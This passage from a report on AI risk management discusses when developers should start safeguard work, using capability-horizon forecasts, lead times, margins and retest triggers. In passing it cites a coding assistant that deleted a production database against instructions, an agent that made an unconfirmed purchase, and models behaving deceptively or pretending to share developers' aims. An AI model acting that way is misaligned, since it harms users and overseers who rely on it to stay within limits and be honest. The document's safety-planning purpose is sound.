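Lead times differ so much that a single start date for all safeguards makes little sense. The table uses the same invented 40-hour threshold and four-month margin, with assumed round-number lead times for four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Assumed lead time | Trigger if the 80% horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
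| Restricting access | 1 month | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| Misuse classifier | 3 months | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| Protecting weights from capable thieves | 12 months | 8.2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| New legislation | 24 months | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |

Work on the safeguards that take longest has to start first, when the evidence for the threat is weakest. At the faster pace, legislators would have to begin when agents can reliably complete only 19-minute tasks. Legislators are unlikely to know by then which attack to guard against, so they have a reason to draft laws that cover testing and reporting in general.

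A developer can also spread the spending over stages. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, starts with cheap preliminary tests. It sets a threshold for general capability and "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones, and leaves the more demanding measures for later.

### Which horizon to track

The formula must use the horizon at the success rate the threat requires. METR's curve is symmetrical, so if the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, the 20% horizon is five times as long as the 50% horizon and 25 times as long as the 80% horizon. A 25-fold difference is about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, an attacker who needs only 20% success could use agents for the same attack about a year and a half before one who needs 80%.

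Published thresholds sometimes imply a low success rate. In the Carnegie Endowment's example commitment, the threshold is reached when AI advice gives a malicious non-expert with, say, six months and $50,000 a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. An assessor who waited for 80% success would start safeguard work far later than intended. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

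Average success rates also need to be supplemented with repeated runs and incident reports. Repeated runs of the few tasks that most resemble the attack can show that an agent has gone from never succeeding to succeeding once in ten attempts, a change that might barely affect its average over 200 tasks. Real-world incidents can reveal abilities that nobody tested, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

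Some incidents happen because agents are unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A reliability discount should therefore lower only the estimated risk of harmful tasks that an agent has to complete successfully, not the risk of accidents.

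Staff impressions are a poor trigger for safeguard work. According to Infobae, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

### How large a margin

If the horizon doubles every four months, a four-month margin protects against underestimating it by up to a factor of two. The largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler found was a factor of 2.3, slightly more than the margin covers.

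The trigger also needs to allow for the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how a "safety buffer" can fail if a developer tests too seldom, because the dangerous capability appears before the next scheduled test. If a developer tests every six months, an agent could pass the trigger the day after a test and go undetected until the next one. Adding six months to the lead time and margin in the invented example gives 22 months, or 5.5 doublings, and lowers the trigger from 2.5 hours to 53 minutes. Testing every three months would allow a trigger of about an hour and a half.

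Tests can also miss a crossing that has already happened. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this mathematically. They put dangers on a single scale of severity and define a sensitivity r, the rate at which tests detect a danger as one moves along the scale. If r is constant, the chance that the tests have revealed a crossing once the agent is a distance x past the threshold is

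1 − e^(−rx)

The average delay is 1/r. If x is the number of horizon doublings past the trigger and r is 1, the tests have a 63% chance of revealing the crossing within one doubling and a 90% chance within 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the faster pace. Nobody has measured r for real tests, so the model is better for comparing testing programmes than for setting a margin. Bova and colleagues conclude that testers should divide their effort between dangers near the current frontier and more severe ones, because tests for severe dangers limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

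Adding every allowance at its worst value would push the trigger down to tasks of a few minutes. A better method is to combine the uncertainties into a range of crossing dates and plan on an early percentile of that range. How early depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a month without protection costs R times as much as a month in which a finished safeguard stands unused. Postponing the safeguard by a month saves one unit if agents have not yet crossed the threshold, and loses R units if they have. The two balance on the date by which the chance of a crossing is

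1 / (R + 1)

If an unprotected month is as bad as having safeguards ready a month early, R is 1 and the developer should plan on the median date. If it is nine times as bad, the developer should plan on the 10th percentile, the date by which there is a 10% chance that agents have crossed the threshold. METR's projection for OpenAI's agents used the 97.5th percentile of capability, which reaches the threshold at the 2.5th percentile of the crossing date. Planning on that date suits a developer for whom an unprotected month is 39 times as bad.

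The choice of percentile can decide whether work is already overdue. Suppose that three doublings remain, and that an assessor puts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the doubling time at 3, 4.5 and 7 months. The crossing is then 9, 13.5 or 21 months away. With a 12-month lead time, a developer who plans on the median starts in six weeks, while one who plans on the 10th percentile should have started three months ago. (An early percentile replaces the margin M for the errors it already includes, and adding M again would count them twice.)

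Forecasters' ranges are often too narrow, though. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She withdrew it within weeks in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. Going from 24 to 40 hours takes less than three months at the November pace, so an assessor who planned on her 80th percentile instead of her median would have started safeguard work only slightly earlier. Assessors who take percentiles from experts should widen the range on the early side.

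### Expiry dates and early retests

A discount is both an estimate of present risk and a reason to wait, and it should stop being a reason to wait much sooner than it stops being a fair estimate. Suppose agents are due to cross the threshold in 21 months, the lead time is 12 months and the margin is four. The discount may describe the agent fairly for most of the 21 months, but it justifies waiting for only the next five. Assessors should use the earlier date as the discount's expiry date, since that is when a developer has to make a decision.

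A usable entry in a risk assessment might read: "Agents complete this type of intrusion in fewer than one run in 20, and their 80% horizon on similar tasks is one hour. These results justify postponing work on weight security until 1 May 2027." The entry should then briefly list the events that would require a retest before that date.

A new model calls for a retest, including one the developer uses only internally. So does a new scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. Other events that call for a retest are an incident in the field, a first success on a task that agents had always failed, and the publication or theft of a model's weights.

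An assessor can find further triggers in the assumptions behind the original finding. METR based its judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions. If one of these statements stopped being true, the assessor would need to review the discount, whatever date it carried.

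Writing the triggers down in advance makes them harder to ignore. A LessWrong post, *Retroactive if-then commitments*, imagines conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI that behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, so companies should pause as if they had committed to do so. The author chose the conditions after seeing which ones models had met, so the exercise is open to hindsight bias. Setting triggers in advance protects assessors from the accusation that they chose them to fit the result.

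### What to do when progress looks flat

Flat results are a reason to start later only if they show that agents have stopped improving. Results can also be flat because there are too few long tasks, the measurement was made late, or developers are between major releases.

In late 2025, for example, METR's 80% horizon for OpenAI's models grew only from 26 minutes to about 30 in three months. A doubling time of seven months would have meant growth to about 36 minutes, and a doubling time of four months to about 47. Both figures fell within the newer model's 95% confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes. METR notes that its measurement errors are highly correlated because all models face the same tasks, so a comparison between two models is more precise than the interval suggests. An assessor could fairly have called progress slow but had little basis for ruling out the faster pace, and the large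 jump to Claude Mythos Preview came a few months later.

A few months without measured growth are only weak evidence of a slower pace. Suppose an assessor considers doubling times of four and seven months equally likely, and that a comparison of two horizons is typically off by a factor of two (one standard deviation). After four months with no measured growth, the probability of the seven-month doubling time rises only from 50% to 58%. After eight months it is 79%, and after twelve it is 95%. A developer who plans on an early percentile should therefore change its plans very little after a flat quarter but a great deal after a flat year, provided that the tests still had room for higher scores and that new models appeared in the meantime.

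If growth stops for four months and then resumes at its old pace, the crossing happens four months later. A longer delay is justified only if the assessor also has reason to expect slower growth afterwards. If the next model returns to the original trend, the crossing date doesn't change.

Apparent accelerations call for the same care. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of results on that test from before reasoning models and could easily have missed an acceleration. The formula may therefore need a slower pace for threats that depend on hard-to-check work than for threats that depend on code.

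The best reason to postpone the start of safeguard work is that a clearly more capable model, tested with a good scaffold and a large budget, still consistently fails the tasks that resemble the attack.

### Objections to starting early

Early safeguards cost money and can delay benefits. If a developer's forecasts are well calibrated, planning on the 10th percentile means it will finish too early nine times out of ten. People who see safeguards finished long before any threat appears may stop believing later warnings. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that the benefits of innovation are hard to predict, so nobody can be sure that a given safeguard is worth the money and delay.

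Most of this burden comes from using a safeguard, though, and the start rule is about when to build one. A developer can train a classifier or prepare identity checks for risky requests and leave them switched off until agents approach the threshold, so ordinary users lose nothing in the meantime. This argument is weaker for weight security, which slows research staff as soon as it is in place, and for a pause, which can't be prepared without burdening someone. Publishing the chosen percentile in advance would also help, because people could then see that finishing early was a form of insurance.

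A careful developer may also lose customers to a careless competitor, and Google writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, which would release a developer if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. This would make the commitments easier to sign, but a developer under pressure will be tempted to decide too readily that the clause applies. Regulation would deal with the problem better, but it takes the longest to put in place.

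Developers who start early may also build the wrong safeguards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, researchers at Google DeepMind argue that it is hard to anticipate which safeguards will suit capabilities far beyond the current frontier, and they expect thresholds and safeguards to change as assessors learn more. This is a good reason to delay a narrow filter for one type of attack, but a weak reason to delay protecting the model weights, which the Carnegie Endowment considers useful against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A later Carnegie article (2024) likens early commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company improves as it learns, and warns against confusing them with the risk management of mature industries.

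Other critics doubt the extrapolation itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. A higher score usually means a better model, but a small increase in score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The start rule can work without equal units, but it assumes that the measured horizon will keep growing at a roughly predictable pace and that the threshold is in the right place on that scale. The essay seriously challenges the second assumption, because a horizon of 40 hours on software tasks may not correspond to any particular level of danger. An assessor can reduce the problem by replacing the horizon with a set of tasks that resemble the attack, ordered by difficulty, and starting safeguard work when agents can do the easier ones.

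Greater uncertainty about the forecast justifies a later start only if it comes with a reason to expect slower progress, such as the limit on training budgets that *metr time horizons now 10x year* describes. In the earlier example with three doublings left, suppose the assessor becomes less sure and lowers the 10th percentile of the doubling time from three months to two. The median crossing is still 13.5 months away, but the early date moves from nine months away to six.

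Barnett and Thiergart argue from the other side that tests can show that an agent has a capability but never that it lacks one, and that dangerous capabilities may arrive at the same time as the easier ones that were supposed to give warning. A start rule could then create false confidence. They conclude that tests indicate the latest point at which a developer has to act. It seems right to treat the start date as a deadline too, so a developer with other reasons for concern should begin sooner. A wide buffer offers some protection against sudden jumps. The best 80% horizon rose more than sevenfold between November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview. A trigger of 2.5 hours for a 40-hour threshold leaves room for a 16-fold rise, so one sevenfold jump would not cross the threshold, but two would.

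The best argument for waiting is that some gaps have persisted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI at 16 minutes, which is 150 times shorter than the hypothetical 40-hour threshold, or 7.2 doublings away. Even if the horizon doubled every four months, it would take 29 months to reach the threshold. Work on a safeguard with a 12-month lead time and a four-month margin would then start in 13 months.

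But the 16-minute figure is based on experts' time. If the 40-hour threshold is based on newcomers' time, it could be as short as four hours for experts. That would leave only 3.9 doublings, so the field horizon would reach the threshold in less than 16 months, and safeguard work should start now. If the field horizon instead doubles every two years, as a fragile fit to OpenAI's figures suggests, it would take more than seven years to reach the threshold. A persistent gap can therefore justify starting later, but only for threats that depend on it, and only while assessors keep finding it in the newest models.

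Finally, some people would rather tie safeguards to harm that has already occurred. Transformer describes a proposal to agree in advance on policy responses to specific conditions, which could include demonstrated harms as well as model capabilities. Observed harm is more convincing than a projection, and it does draw resources to safety work. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face attack. The Carnegie Endowment also thinks that risks that build up through many small incidents may be easier to handle by noticing problems and reacting to them.

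If a developer waits for harm before starting work on safeguards, the work will begin too late to prevent a single catastrophe. Harm works better as an additional trigger for starting earlier than planned. A developer should not delay the work because no harm has occurred, since agents just below a threshold may cause no visible harm.

### Three policies compared

A developer can treat a reliability discount in three ways when deciding when to start safeguard work. It can apply the discount in full and start only when agents are reliable enough for the attack. It can give the discount an expiry date and apply the start rule to the discounted horizon. Or it can ignore the discount when timing safeguards but keep it when estimating present risk.

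To compare them, suppose that agents have a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The threshold is the same invented one of 40 hours at 80% success, the lead time is 12 months and the trigger is 2.5 hours. The developer expects the horizon to double every four months. The last column assumes that someone discovers a scaffold today that removes the whole discount, raising the 80% horizon to five hours.

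| Policy | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months, as expected | Every 7 months | Discount disappears today, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount fully | 12 months unprotected | 12 months unprotected | 12 months unprotected | 12 months unprotected |
| Discount with an expiry date | Ready on time | Ready 4 months early | Ready 16 months early | Ready on time if the developer retests at once |
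| Ignore the discount for timing | Ready 4 months early | Ready 9 months early | Ready 25 months early | Ready on time |

Discounting fully leaves the same 12-month gap in every case, because the developer always starts a full lead time too late. The gap is more dangerous when the trend is faster, because the horizon grows 16-fold over those 12 months if it doubles every three months, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven. Full discounting makes sense only for safeguards that a developer can put in place almost immediately, such as stopping a risky job.

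The expiry date works well as long as somebody keeps checking the discount. Its four-month margin is just long enough to cover a doubling time of three months. But if the discount disappears today and nobody checks before the planned retest, the developer will be unprotected for about five months.

Ignoring the discount when scheduling safeguard work avoids that danger, because the 50% horizon is already past the trigger and work starts today. The drawback is that the safeguards are ready before they are needed for five months longer at the expected pace of progress, or nine months longer if progress is slow. The developer can still truthfully say that present agents are too unreliable for the attack, so it has no reason to restrict today's users.

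The choice between ignoring the discount and giving it an expiry date with regular retests depends on how likely the discount is to disappear unnoticed. If that chance is 10%, ignoring the discount is better at the expected pace whenever a month without a needed safeguard is more than nine times as bad as a month with an unneeded one. That condition probably holds for the theft of a model that could do catastrophic damage, and securing the weights takes so long that a late start is hard to make up. For a classifier that takes three months to put in place and would mostly prevent ordinary fraud, the expiry date and retests are better.
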